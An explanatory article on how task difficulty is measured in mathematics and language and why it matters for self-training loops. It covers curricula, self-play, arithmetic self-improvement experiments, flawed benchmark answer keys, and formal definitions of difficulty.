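# Measuring task difficulty in mathematics and natural language, and its role in AI self-improvement

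## Why does a model that trains itself need to know which tasks are hard?

In machine learning, self-improvement means repeatedly training a model on solutions, or on tasks and solutions, that it produced itself. Developers use it because good training problems are slow to write. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) notes that people already put much effort into producing questions at a suitable level for the newest models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which surveyed 1,250 papers, found the term also used more broadly, for everything from a model revising its own draft to systems that carry out AI research. Task difficulty matters most for the narrower meaning, repeated training, because a training loop needs some rule for choosing which tasks the model practises.

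Suppose a model can reliably add 16-digit numbers and improves by training on its own answers. More 16-digit sums would change it very little, since it already gets them right. It would get nearly all 60-digit sums wrong, and a model that trains on its own wrong answers tends to get worse. Sums of 17 digits are about right, because the model can answer most of them correctly without ever having seen one, and after training on those answers it can move on to 18. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to take a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, from 16 digits to 100 without supplying any more correct answers. Choosing the next task was easy because the number of digits showed how hard each sum was.

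Most of mathematics and nearly all language tasks have nothing so easy to count, so researchers use difficulty proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for difficulty. Common proxies include the model's success rate, human ratings, solution length, and estimates from statistical models fitted to the results of many test-takers.

### How the loop works

In each round of self-training, the model attempts a batch of tasks, and a check or filter selects the answers worth keeping. The model trains on those answers, and the updated model starts the next round, usually with harder tasks.

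A strong check uses a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer, such as a code executor or the Lean proof checker. Where no verifier exists, developers can use a weaker check and keep an answer only if several separately trained models give the same one, as Lee and colleagues did for multiplication. Training methods also differ. Lee and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own answers that passed the filter. The usual method for language models is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same task several times and receives a reward for each attempt, typically 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

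Systems differ most in where their tasks come from. In the simplest version, people supply the tasks, or write a short program that does, and the model produces only the answers. The addition experiment is of this type. A person fixes the difficulty schedule, which adds one digit per round.

Other systems select from a fixed pool of existing problems. *Learning on the Job* (2025) describes one that estimates the model's chance of solving each problem and picks those with a chance between 0.2 and 0.6, preferring problems relevant to the tasks the model will later face. A rule like this for choosing which tasks a model trains on, and in what order, is called a curriculum. But in *Frontier Learning* (2026), Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues point out that a pool stops being useful once the model reliably solves everything in it. They replaced the pool with a program that kept producing new problems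 near the model's limit. On one task, DICE, their model scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for methods that had levelled off.

In self-play, the model also invents the tasks. A proposer writes a task and a solver attempts it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave both roles to a single model. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it. A code executor runs the program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise records the output. As solver, the model must then work out a missing piece, such as the output when given the program and input. The proposer earns no reward for a task that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong.

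*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses majority voting instead of an executor. Its solver answers each invented mathematics question ten times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The question enters the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match that answer. The share that match is an agreement rate. It can differ from the success rate, the probability that the model solves the task correctly, because the most common answer may be wrong.

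A faulty difficulty measure does more harm in self-play than with a fixed pool of problems, where the developer wastes some training on unsuitable ones. In self-play, the measure helps determine the proposer's reward, so training pushes the proposer towards whatever the faulty measure rewards.

### Too easy and too hard

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task and all eight are correct, every attempt earns the same reward. None scores above the average, so the update doesn't reinforce any attempt over the others. The same happens when all eight are wrong. Foster and colleagues prove that most existing reinforcement learning methods fail to learn from either kind of question.

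A task the model never solves is a more serious problem than one it always solves. When it always solves a task, it has already learned most of what the task can teach. When it never solves one, it still has plenty to learn but no correct attempt to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning runs, describes 156 steps wasted on a task far too hard for the base model to solve even occasionally. Better algorithms may not help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, even when they tried three published methods designed for rare or absent rewards. In a loop without a verifier, the model can even get worse, because it learns to imitate its own wrong answers.

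Training on easy tasks can also do harm. *Chart-RL* (2026) compared training on easy and on hard questions about charts. Accuracy on the easy questions rose quickly to about 0.9 and stayed there, and the resulting model did worse on both test benchmarks. Accuracy on the hard questions kept rising from 0.2, and that model improved. Even these hard questions were ones the model could already solve in about one attempt in five when training began.

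The cleanest test of the idea comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. Then they applied reinforcement learning with problems from one of four ranges: 7–10 operations, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20. To distinguish new ability from better consistency, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts succeeded. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just past what the models had seen, consistently raised this score on the harder problems, by up to 42%. No training range raised the score on problems of 2 to 10 operations; the models only became more reliable at what they could already do. This is good evidence that training at the edge of a model's ability matters, but the experimenters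 could tell how hard a problem was from its number of operations.

### What a task generator provides

Zhang and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, had a task generator, a program that produces valid tasks at a chosen difficulty. For example, a program can make a 17-digit addition task by drawing two random 17-digit numbers. The task is always valid, the program can compute the answer, and the number of digits sets the difficulty. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of more than 100 generators with matching verifiers, in areas from algebra to common games. *Reasoning Core* (2026), another collection, adds a single difficulty level that controls settings such as the length of a plan or the number of variables.

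Even when a program generates the tasks, its settings are a less reliable guide to difficulty than a measurement. In Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, a generator can vary the count and size of the numbers, the range of the target and the permitted operations. Faro and colleagues warn that these settings interact and that raising one does not always make the puzzle harder for a given model. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about arguments, has fifteen configurations of growing complexity and describes them as "structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty".

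A mathematics competition problem is valid and has a known answer because its setters worked on both, but it has no setting that would make it, say, ten per cent harder. Changing a number may leave it just as hard, make it trivial or leave it with no solution. If a model writes a new problem in the same style, we also can't be sure that the problem is valid or that its answer is correct. Asking the model for a hard problem doesn't guarantee one either. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), experts reviewed the output of a pipeline that aimed for hard problems and found everything from easy to hard.

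Almost any report can be used for a summarisation task, but it will have many good summaries, so there is no single correct answer to compare with. No program can determine whether a summary left out the most important point. Chen and colleagues found that for tasks without a checkable signal, such as creative writing and dialogue, no substitute yet comes close to the reliability of running code. There is also no setting that controls how hard a summarisation task is. Page count is a poor measure of difficulty, since forty pages of meeting minutes may be easier to summarise than a four-page legal opinion.

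### Length, ambiguity, wrong answer keys and learning value

Length, the most tempting substitute for difficulty, is unreliable even for addition. Lee and colleagues found that sums were much harder for a transformer when written in the normal order than when written backwards, with the same number of digits. When a sum is written backwards, each digit of the answer depends on two digits and a carry. In the normal order, the model has to produce the leading digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry from the far end. Difficulty also depends on what the model was trained on. For a model trained on multiplications of up to five digits by five, Lee and colleagues count six digits by one as harder than five by five, because the training included no six-digit numbers.

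Ambiguous tasks look hard because attempts at them disagree or fail. In one primary-school problem in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), a grasshopper jumps 13 inches, which is 2 inches farther than "the grasshopper", and the question is how far the frog jumped. The official answer is 11. The problem's writer presumably meant "farther than the frog", but a solver has to guess that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that very low agreement in their own loop often means that a question is ill-posed or its voted answer is unreliable. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) notes that fixing a bug in a task sometimes turns the task from very hard to very easy.

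If the answer key is wrong, a task appears harder as the model gets better. In another problem from the same collection, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, but the key lists 9. A model that correctly answers 6 every time has a measured success rate of zero, the same as on an unsolved research problem. Sometimes the key is right but the marking fails. *ASyMOB* (2025) found an Olympiad-level question whose stored answer contains a stray comma, so an automatic comparison rejects the correct formula. The same paper puts labelling and formatting errors in existing mathematics benchmarks at up to 5–10%. To allow for such errors, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into errors by the model, by the grader and in the benchmark, and counts only the model's own.

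These defects are concentrated among the tasks that look hardest. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of programming tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions. That figure covers only the often-failed tasks, but a search for hard problems would pick out those same tasks. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. In one example from The Decoder's report on that audit, the instructions call for one space and the hidden test requires two.

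Difficulty is hardest to tell apart from learning value, which is how much training on a task improves performance on the tasks one cares about. A sound task of moderate difficulty may have no learning value. Prakash and Buvanesh got their model to solve the ten-branch graph by adding graphs with five branches of five nodes to its training data. Adding graphs with two branches of five nodes, or five branches of two, did not help. The model learned to solve these easier graphs, so they did supply a training signal, but it learned the wrong habits from them. With two branches it learned to try two and stop, and with very short branches it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) drops difficulty from the proposer's reward. It briefly trains a copy of the model on the invented questions and rewards the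 proposer according to how much the copy improves on real problems that the original model failed in all 128 attempts.

### The argument and where it is open to dispute

With those distinctions in place, the case for treating difficulty as a bottleneck runs as follows:

1. Self-improvement needs tasks at the edge of the model's ability, which it solves sometimes but not always.
2. Finding or inventing such tasks requires a measure of difficulty.
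3. Mathematics and natural language have no reliable measure.
4. The lack of one therefore limits self-improvement in those domains.

The claim about the edge of ability has the strongest support, from the proofs by Foster and colleagues and the controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues. There is more reason to doubt that a model needs a measure of difficulty. Prakash and Buvanesh found that training on a mix of every graph size they had, including useless ones, also got the model to solve the hard task, without anyone choosing the right level. But they tested one small model on one kind of puzzle, and their approach requires tasks that already span the range of difficulty. Lee and colleagues found that their models tolerated some imprecision in the schedule, and more of it after many rounds of training.

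Lee and colleagues call how to formalise difficulty in mathematics and language an open question. A developer can partly fill this gap by running the model on a task and counting its successes. However, *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) stresses that a reliable estimate takes many attempts per candidate task, which requires a lot of compute when each attempt is a long piece of software work. The developer also needs a correct answer to mark the attempts against, and a score of zero could mean either that the problem is hard or that it is broken.

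Self-improvement may instead be limited by how reliably answers can be checked. Chen and colleagues observe that it is strongest where verifiers are most reliable and degrades where answers cannot be checked. Comparing addition with summarising cannot separate this explanation from the one based on difficulty, because addition has both a verifier and a difficulty setting, while summarising has neither. Competition mathematics is more informative because its answers can be checked but it has no difficulty setting.

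## What happens when difficulty can be set exactly, as in arithmetic?

Arithmetic offers close to ideal conditions for self-improvement because task generators can set difficulty exactly. Lee and colleagues studied how far a model can improve under these conditions and what makes self-improvement fail. Their main model was a transformer with 14 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained it from scratch on one task at a time: addition, multiplication, copying or reversing a string of digits, or finding the shortest route through a maze.

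They gave every problem a whole-number difficulty. For addition and multiplication, difficulty is the number of digits in the longer number. For copying and reversing, it is the length of the string. A maze has two measures of difficulty: the number of hops (moves between neighbouring points) on the route from start to finish, and the total number of points.

### The procedure, round by round

The procedure is simplest in reverse addition, where both numbers and the answer are written backwards:

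1. A program generates 2 million sums of 1 to 16 digits with correct answers. Training on this dataset, D₀, produces the first model, M₀.
2. The program draws 50,000 new 17-digit sums without answers. M₀ answers them, and the sums with these answers, right or wrong, become the dataset D₁.
3. Training continues for 1,500 steps on D₀ and D₁ together, which produces M₁.
4. M₁ answers 50,000 sums of 18 digits, which become D₂. Training on D₀, D₁ and D₂ produces M₂, and each later round adds one more digit.

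Round r adds the dataset Dᵣ = {(x, Mᵣ₋₁(x))}, where x is a new problem at that round's difficulty and Mᵣ₋₁(x) is the previous model's answer. About half of the training examples in each round come from the newest dataset and the rest from all the earlier ones, so the original correct answers stay in the training data.

The other tasks follow the same pattern, but the harder ones also need a filter that removes suspect answers before training.

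| Task | Difficulty | Range with correct answers | Range after self-improvement | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | Digits | 1–16 | About 100 | None |
| Copying and reversing | String length | 1–10 | Over 120 | None |
| Forward addition | Digits | 1–10 | About 70 | Answer length |
| Multiplication | Digits | Up to 5 by 5 | 9 by 9 | Answer length and voting |
| Mazes of 30 points | Hops | 1–9 | 30 | Voting |

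### Forward addition and the length filter

Without a filter, the model's accuracy on forward addition (addition in the normal written order) began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed. Models often leave out part of the answer when a problem is longer than those in their training data, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer more than two digits shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, they ran 60 rounds and kept accuracy above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits.

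The filter needs the difficulty setting but no answer key. Two 30-digit numbers always add up to a number of 30 or 31 digits, so a 26-digit answer must be wrong. In a batch of mixed sizes, a short answer might be the correct answer to a short sum. *Position as Probability* (2025) calls this kind of filter a "hard-coded proxy" and argues that it gave the models a crucial supervision signal. That is fair for forward addition, but reverse addition and copying worked without the filter. The filter also makes it harder to tell whether difficulty or checking limits self-improvement, because the difficulty setting supplied part of the check.

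Digit count doesn't fully capture the difficulty of addition because it ignores carrying. Adding 55555 and 44444 involves no carries, while adding 55555 and 44445 involves a carry in every column, yet both sums have a difficulty of five by digit count. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so Lee and colleagues built a separate test with at least 500 examples for each chain length. They gave it to models that had started with sums of up to 10 digits and gone through ten rounds. With 20 carries in a row, accuracy dropped to 80% on forward addition but stayed nearly perfect on reverse addition.

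### Mazes

Lee and colleagues trained three models separately on mazes and kept a self-generated route only if all three produced it. The models went from routes of 9 hops to routes of 30 using this vote. The quality of the routes fell each round without the vote, until the process collapsed.

However, hop count is a less convincing measure of difficulty than digit count. These mazes had about 30 points and no loops, so longer routes required longer answers but left fewer ways to go wrong. A route of nearly 30 hops passes through almost every point and leaves hardly any wrong turns. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the route at 9 hops and adding three points to the maze each round. In that experiment, voting kept the accuracy of the self-generated data above 99.7%.

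Mazes also make it possible to compare voting with a verifier, since a program can easily check whether each move follows an existing connection and whether the route ends in the right place. Checking the moves helped much more than checking only the end point. Voting did about as well as the verifier, so agreement between models can sometimes replace a check against the rules of the task. However, these models were all initially trained on 5 million correct examples, and agreement is weaker evidence when models make the same mistakes.

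### Multiplication

Multiplication was the hardest task to extend. The model multiplies the first number by each digit of the second in turn, writing out the partial products and running totals before the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that without these intermediate steps a model generalises so poorly to larger numbers that self-improvement isn't feasible.

Training on multiplication started with 5 million correct examples of up to 5 by 5 digits. Going directly to 6 by 6 gave poor results, so the researchers let only one of the two numbers grow at a time. The first round added problems of 6 by 1 and 1 by 6 digits, the next 6 by 2 and 2 by 6, and so on up to 6 by 6. All of these problems have a difficulty of six on the paper's own scale, which was fine enough for addition. The researchers discovered only by trying it that the scale was too coarse for multiplication.

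Smaller steps weren't enough either. After seven rounds without a filter, accuracy on 6-by-6 problems was only 13.7%. The models often skipped intermediate steps, and results varied widely between models that differed only in the random seed used in training.

Voting takes advantage of this variation, because models that err in different ways seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. Lee and colleagues trained five models with different seeds and kept an answer only if at least four of them gave it. On 5-by-6 problems, the five models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Voting provides no training answers for the remaining problems.

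Voting alone worked better than length filtering alone. Together they gave nearly perfect accuracy on 6-by-6 problems after seven rounds and on 9-by-9 problems after 31.

This approach takes five training runs instead of one, and there seems to be no easy way to avoid the extra runs. When Lee and colleagues trained a single model on five times as much of its own unfiltered data, it did worse than with the smaller amount. Five models trained on one shared set of self-generated answers also did worse on larger problems than five that each generated their own. Starting all five from the same correct examples made little difference.

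### How large a step is safe?

A model's answers are accurate enough to train on only up to some distance beyond its training data, which Lee and colleagues call the "safe range" for the next round. The model gets too many problems beyond this range wrong, and performance then breaks down.

After each round, they counted how many lengths beyond the training data the model could handle with over 99% accuracy. In copying and reverse addition, this number grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds completed. One plausible reason is that an extra digit matters less as the numbers get longer. Going from 16 digits to 17 lengthens a sum by about 6%, and going from 80 to 81 by little more than 1%.

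As the range widens, adding one digit per round becomes needlessly slow. Suppose a model can always handle sums 10% longer than those it has trained on. Going from 50 digits to 100 takes 50 rounds if each round adds one digit, but only eight if each round increases the length by 10%. Lee and colleagues sped up the schedule in this way by sampling problems from every length on which the model scored above 99%. Progress was much faster on both copying and reverse addition. For multiplication, they added more combinations of digit lengths as training went on and reached 10 by 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41.

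Lee and colleagues determined which lengths the model could handle from its accuracy on test problems with known answers. A developer who had correct answers to the harder problems could train on them directly. The researchers acknowledge that test accuracy isn't normally available and that a practical version would need a proxy. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses a similar rule for artificial proof problems, where a program sets how far ahead the model has to look. Training moves to the next stage once accuracy on recent examples passes a threshold, which also requires correct answers.

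The size of a safe step also depends on the model and the task. Lee and colleagues repeated reverse addition with two pretrained Llama language models, of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The larger one generalised further in each round, and both progressed faster than the small model trained from scratch. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that a one-layer transformer can double the length of the problems it solves at each stage of self-training, for tasks that involve tracking a value through a series of operations. For multiplication, by contrast, adding one digit to both numbers was too large a step.

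### Error avalanches

When a step is too large or a filter too weak, errors build up from one round to the next. If some of the model's 20-digit answers are wrong, training on them makes the next model worse at 21 digits, and its answers then contain even more errors. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". In reverse addition, they found that each new model's accuracy at one digit more was usually lower than the accuracy of the data it was trained on.

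To find out how much error it takes to start an avalanche, they first looked at the mistakes the models made on their own. Wrong digits were mostly off by one, and missing digits were mostly near the end of the answer. They then added artificial errors of four kinds to the training data for reverse addition:

- a random number of the same length in place of the answer
- changes of one, up or down, in the last three digits
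- one to three digits missing from the last three positions
- changed digits and missing digits together

They added these errors at round 5 or round 20, in varying amounts, and ran five more rounds. The models tolerated errors up to a threshold, beyond which accuracy crashed. The threshold was higher when the errors were added at round 20 than at round 5. Errors that resembled the model's own mistakes did more damage than random numbers.

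In a related test, a model that had reached 18 digits was trained on 19-digit sums with random answers mixed in, while its data for shorter sums was left unchanged. It still performed well when 80% of the 19-digit answers were random. At the same level of accuracy, self-generated answers did more harm than random ones, probably because random errors have no pattern to learn, whereas a model's own errors are systematic and training reinforces them. Consistent with this, accuracy on 19-digit sums that a model had once got wrong fell further in later rounds. The model could still improve on new and longer sums, as long as wrong answers didn't dominate its training data.

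Training on more of its own answers doesn't help a model that already makes too many errors. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits, then varied the number of self-generated 11-digit examples from 10,000 to 1 million. Models that started below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums got worse as the number rose, while the number had no clear effect on models above 98%. So this kind of self-training loop needs problems that the model already solves at rates far higher than the 20% to 60% that some reinforcement learning curricula aim for. The loop imitates every answer that passes the filter, whereas reinforcement learning with a verifier can discard or penalise wrong attempts.

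### Later experiments on the same tasks

The strongest challenge to these results is *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same schedule to forward addition, adding one digit per round with the same length filter. The models had trained on sums of 3 to 7 digits and could already handle 8. They reached 9 digits in the first round and got no further in 15 more rounds. From 10 digits on, most of their answers were wrong but had the right number of digits, so they passed the filter.

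The two results don't contradict each other, since Lee and colleagues started from a wider range of lengths, and Shin and colleagues tested only two starting models. But the later result shows that the method can fail even with an exact difficulty setting and a schedule that has worked before. Success depends on how far a particular model generalises beyond its training data, which Shin and colleagues describe as "hard to know in advance".

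Their alternative is to build the answer to a hard problem from the answers to easier ones. To add 1133 and 2244, the model adds 11 to 22 and 33 to 44, and a program joins the results to make 3377. This goes wrong when a carry crosses the join. For 1160 + 2245, the parts give 33 and 105, which join to make 33105 instead of 3405. A filter removes every such case. Starting from the same models that had stalled at 9 digits, this method reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length. In a separate set of runs, accuracy at 23 digits was 80% with the filter and 11% without it.

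With this method, the model only has to be able to solve the parts of a problem, so the size of the step matters less. But someone has to know how to split the problem and join the answers. Shin and colleagues also tried the method on short computer programs made of a chain of commands, where the number of commands sets the difficulty. After three rounds, their models wrote 83–94% of chains of two to six commands correctly, compared with at most 11% for models that learned from their own attempts at the whole chain. Unlike most mathematics problems, the instructions already listed the steps one by one.

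Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to the size of increases in difficulty, even without a set schedule. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained two existing language models to multiply numbers of equal length. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed 90% accuracy within 100 training steps when trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit problems, but was still at zero after 1,000 steps when trained only on 5-digit problems.

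They then trained on several lengths at once. For the smaller model, they compared a mix of every length from 3 to 9 digits with a mix of only 3, 6 and 9. For the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, they compared 4, 6 and 10 digits with 4, 10 and 18. When the lengths were closely spaced, each became learnable soon after the one before it, but when the gaps were wide, accuracy on the longest problems stayed at zero. A gap of three digits was too wide for the smaller model, while the larger one could learn across a gap of four.

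*Teaching by Failure* (Vejendla, 2025) defines a hard sum as one that the current model gets wrong. Each round collects such sums and retrains the model on them, using correct answers from a calculator, which removes the risk of an error avalanche. On a measure of accuracy at unseen lengths that runs from 0 to 1, this scored 0.61, compared with 0.15 for a curriculum with fixed stages of increasing length. The method still relies on a length setting, because the program that proposes the sums draws longer numbers in later rounds.

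### From digits to mathematics and language

Lee and colleagues leave open how to formalise difficulty in mathematics and language, and they warn that sampling real datasets by difficulty is often noisy. When a program cannot generate the problems, a developer also needs another source of problems at each level of difficulty.

Their models tolerated an inexact schedule, especially after many rounds or when pretrained, which makes a rough measure of difficulty more promising than the failures in multiplication might suggest. But the models were only tolerating steps a few digits too far along a scale that puts problems in roughly the right order. A proxy for difficulty in mathematics may get the order wrong and place a problem far beyond the model's reach among the easy ones. None of these experiments tested how many such misplaced problems a model can withstand.

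## Is there a formal definition of difficulty for mathematics?

Several formal definitions of difficulty exist, but none of them does for mathematics what digit count did for addition. To be usable in a self-training loop, a definition would have to meet four requirements:

- It refers to a solver and a budget, since a problem may be out of reach in a thousand steps of computation and routine in a million.
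- It survives rewording, so that stating the same problem differently doesn't change its difficulty much.
- A program can compute it before anyone has solved the task.
- It picks out the tasks one step beyond those the solver has mastered.

Digit count ignores the solver, but a program can read it off an unsolved sum, and 17 plainly comes after 16.

Statement length, the obvious generalization of digit count to other problems, is a poor measure of difficulty. Multiplying the primes 1009 and 7919 takes a minute or two with pencil and paper. The reverse problem, finding the two primes whose product is 7,990,271, takes about as many characters to state, but someone who tries the primes in order must rule out 168 of them before reaching 1009. The difference in work grows quickly as the primes get longer. The answer is also short, and one multiplication is enough to check it, so all the difficulty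 lies in finding it. Arana and Stafford (2023) draw the same distinction between discovering a proof and checking one in *On the difficulty of discovering mathematical proofs*. They note that logicians have studied the difficulty of checking far more, and have made little progress on formal measures of the difficulty of discovery.

### Search cost

One way to measure the difficulty of finding a solution is to count the steps a systematic search would take. The standard example is universal search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised in the 1970s. It applies to any problem where a program can check a proposed solution. In phase i, the search runs every program of up to i bits. A program of l bits gets 2^(i−l) steps, including those used to check its output, so shorter programs get more steps. The search stops when an output passes the check.

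A program that is l bits long and needs t steps therefore succeeds in about phase l + log₂ t. Suppose three programs solve a problem:

| Length l | Steps t | Cost, l + log₂ t |
|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 33,554,432 (2²⁵) | 37 |
| 20 bits | 1,024 (2¹⁰) | 30 |
| 35 bits | 4 (2²) | 37 |

The search finds the 20-bit program before the other two, in phase 30, so the problem has a difficulty of 30. No program in Levin's scheme is the beginning of another, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. The whole search takes fewer than 2³¹ steps (about 2.1 billion), and each extra unit of difficulty doubles that limit.

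*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) defines task difficulty using this cost. A task is a family of problems, such as division, and its difficulty is the lowest cost of any program that performs well enough on the family. If results vary by chance, the definition adds the logarithm of the number of trials needed to confirm that a program is good enough.

The definition does not work for a single problem. Both 6/3 and 1252/626 equal 2, so a program that prints "2" solves either of them without dividing. Hernández-Orallo concludes that a single problem's difficulty can be defined only relative to its family. For each level of accuracy on the family, he takes the program that reaches it with the fewest resources. The problem's difficulty is the smallest amount of resources used by any of these programs that also solves the problem.

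His main example is a test that researchers have given to dolphins and sea lions, in which the subject picks the panel with fewer dots. The dots vary in size. A program that always picks the left panel takes almost no computation and is right half the time. One that samples random points in each panel and picks the lighter panel is right 74.6% of the time with ten points per panel and 86.75% of the time with 100. A pair of panels is easy if a crude program like these gets it right. It is harder if the panel with fewer dots is also the darker one, because then the program has to count.

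For mathematics, the problem then becomes which family to choose. The problem 1252/626 clearly belongs with other divisions, but a competition problem could belong to many families and would have a different difficulty in each. Difficulty also depends on the programming language. Two division methods may be equally short and fast overall but differ in which divisions are easy.

Most rewordings of a problem barely change the search effort needed to solve it, because a short program can translate one wording into the other. But this measure doesn't depend on what a particular model has learned, so researchers can't use it to choose which problem that model should try next. They also can't calculate it in advance, and Hernández-Orallo calls finding the best program the hardest part of estimating difficulty.

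### Shortest proof length

Printing the answer is less of a shortcut for theorems, because the program has to print a whole proof. This suggests using the length of the shortest proof as a simpler measure of difficulty.

Proof length is a reasonable guide to difficulty for at least one automated prover. *Finding Proofs in Tarskian Geometry* (2016) describes running a prover called OTTER on 214 geometry theorems. The researchers counted a theorem as easy if it had a proof of 40 steps or fewer, a cut-off they call "somewhat arbitrary", which left 29 hard ones. They expected OTTER to have a good chance of finding proofs of up to 40 steps, but to find much longer ones only occasionally. To their surprise, it found a 108-step proof of a major result entirely automatically. Another theorem looked hard until a short proof was found with a different search strategy.

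However, the shortest proof depends on which results the library already contains. Suppose a theorem's shortest proof has 50 lines, of which 40 establish a lemma. Once someone adds the lemma to the library, the proof needs only 11 lines, one to cite the lemma and 10 to finish. The theorem hasn't changed, and it is no easier for a solver that doesn't know the lemma. The proof can shrink much more if it uses a lemma repeatedly. Arana and Stafford cite a result by the logician Richard Statman that some statements have exponentially shorter proofs with lemmas than without.

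A short proof of this kind may still be hard to find, because the right lemma is seldom obvious. *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving Reveals Tradeoff Between Computational Time* (2015) proves that even deciding whether adding a candidate formula shortens the shortest proof is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Nor can any formula give an upper limit on the shortest proof from the length of the theorem. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable:

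1. Count the statement's symbols and compute f(n).
2. List every string of up to f(n) symbols, which is a finite list.
3. Check whether any string on the list is a valid proof of the statement. If none is, the statement has no proof.

But no program can decide whether a statement is provable in the standard systems for mathematics, a result that *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) traces to Gödel, Church and Turing. So f cannot exist. For any computable limit, even one that grows far faster than 2ⁿ, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds it. Counting lines instead of symbols makes the problem harder, because a line can be any length. Arana and Stafford cite Samuel Buss's proof that no program can decide whether a formula has a proof of k lines or fewer.

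The problem remains even in areas where a program can decide every question, such as Presburger arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that the length of the shortest proofs of some true statements in Presburger arithmetic grows as 2^(2^(cn)), where n is the length of the statement and c is a constant. When cn is 10, this number has 309 digits.

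These results are about worst cases, so they don't rule out a useful estimate for ordinary problems. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the questions mathematicians choose to study may be easier or harder than arbitrary statements. They compare this to testing whether a number is prime, where numbers of the form 2^m − 1 have a special, faster test. A training loop could use an estimate that fails on some theorems if it were right about most of those in the training set.

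Some researchers measure a proof's structure instead of its length. Arana and Stafford examine measures that turn a proof into a network of linked formulas and count how many holes a surface needs (a flat sheet has none, a doughnut has one) before the network fits on it without crossing lines. The idea is that a proof whose network needs more holes should be harder to discover. They argue that a recent version by Alessandra Carbone fails to measure how hard a proof is to discover and that Statman's earlier version does somewhat better, though neither can be applied until a proof has been found.

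GeoGebra Discovery, a geometry program, rates a theorem's difficulty from the algebraic expression linking its hypotheses to its conclusion. *Showing Proofs, Assessing Difficulty with GeoGebra Discovery* (2024) reports that some Olympiad problems rated much higher than school problems, as they should. It is still an open question how much the rating changes when the same theorem is stated differently.

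### The shortest hint

A definition based on hints comes closer to what a training loop needs. For a fixed solver and budget, a task's difficulty is the length of the shortest hint that lets the solver finish within the budget. A task the solver can already do needs no hint, so its difficulty is zero. For a solver that can multiply and divide but has no method for factoring, multiplying 1009 by 7919 has difficulty zero. Factoring 7,990,271 has a difficulty of at most ten bits, which is enough to write 1009 in binary.

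Hint length is closely related to how much search a task takes, but it is measured for a trained solver rather than a bare machine. If the solver can check its answers, it can try all 2,047 hints of up to ten bits, and each extra bit doubles the work. The definition also handles lemmas sensibly, since a new lemma makes a theorem easier only for a solver that has learned it. Tasks with very short hints are natural candidates for the next step of self-improvement.

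But a hint can give away the answer. "It's 2" is a very short hint for 1252/626, and equally short for a research problem whose answer is 2. Requiring a full proof helps, but the shortest hint would still be hard to find. Someone who knows a solution can write a hint and test it. If it works, its length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest hint. To show that nothing shorter works, they would have to try every shorter hint, which is infeasible at 100 bits. For an unsolved problem, people may not know what to put in the hint. Pointwise V-information is a related but more practical measure for language tasks. It measures, in bits, how much a task's text helps a family of models predict the answer.

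### Neighbouring theorems

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, don't give each theorem a difficulty score. They define when two theorems are close. Theorems x and y can be neighbours if every prover f in some class, such as a family of language models, succeeds on them at nearly equal rates:

|succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ ε

Here succ(x, f) is f's success rate on x. Connecting neighbouring theorems forms a graph that a self-play loop can explore one step at a time.

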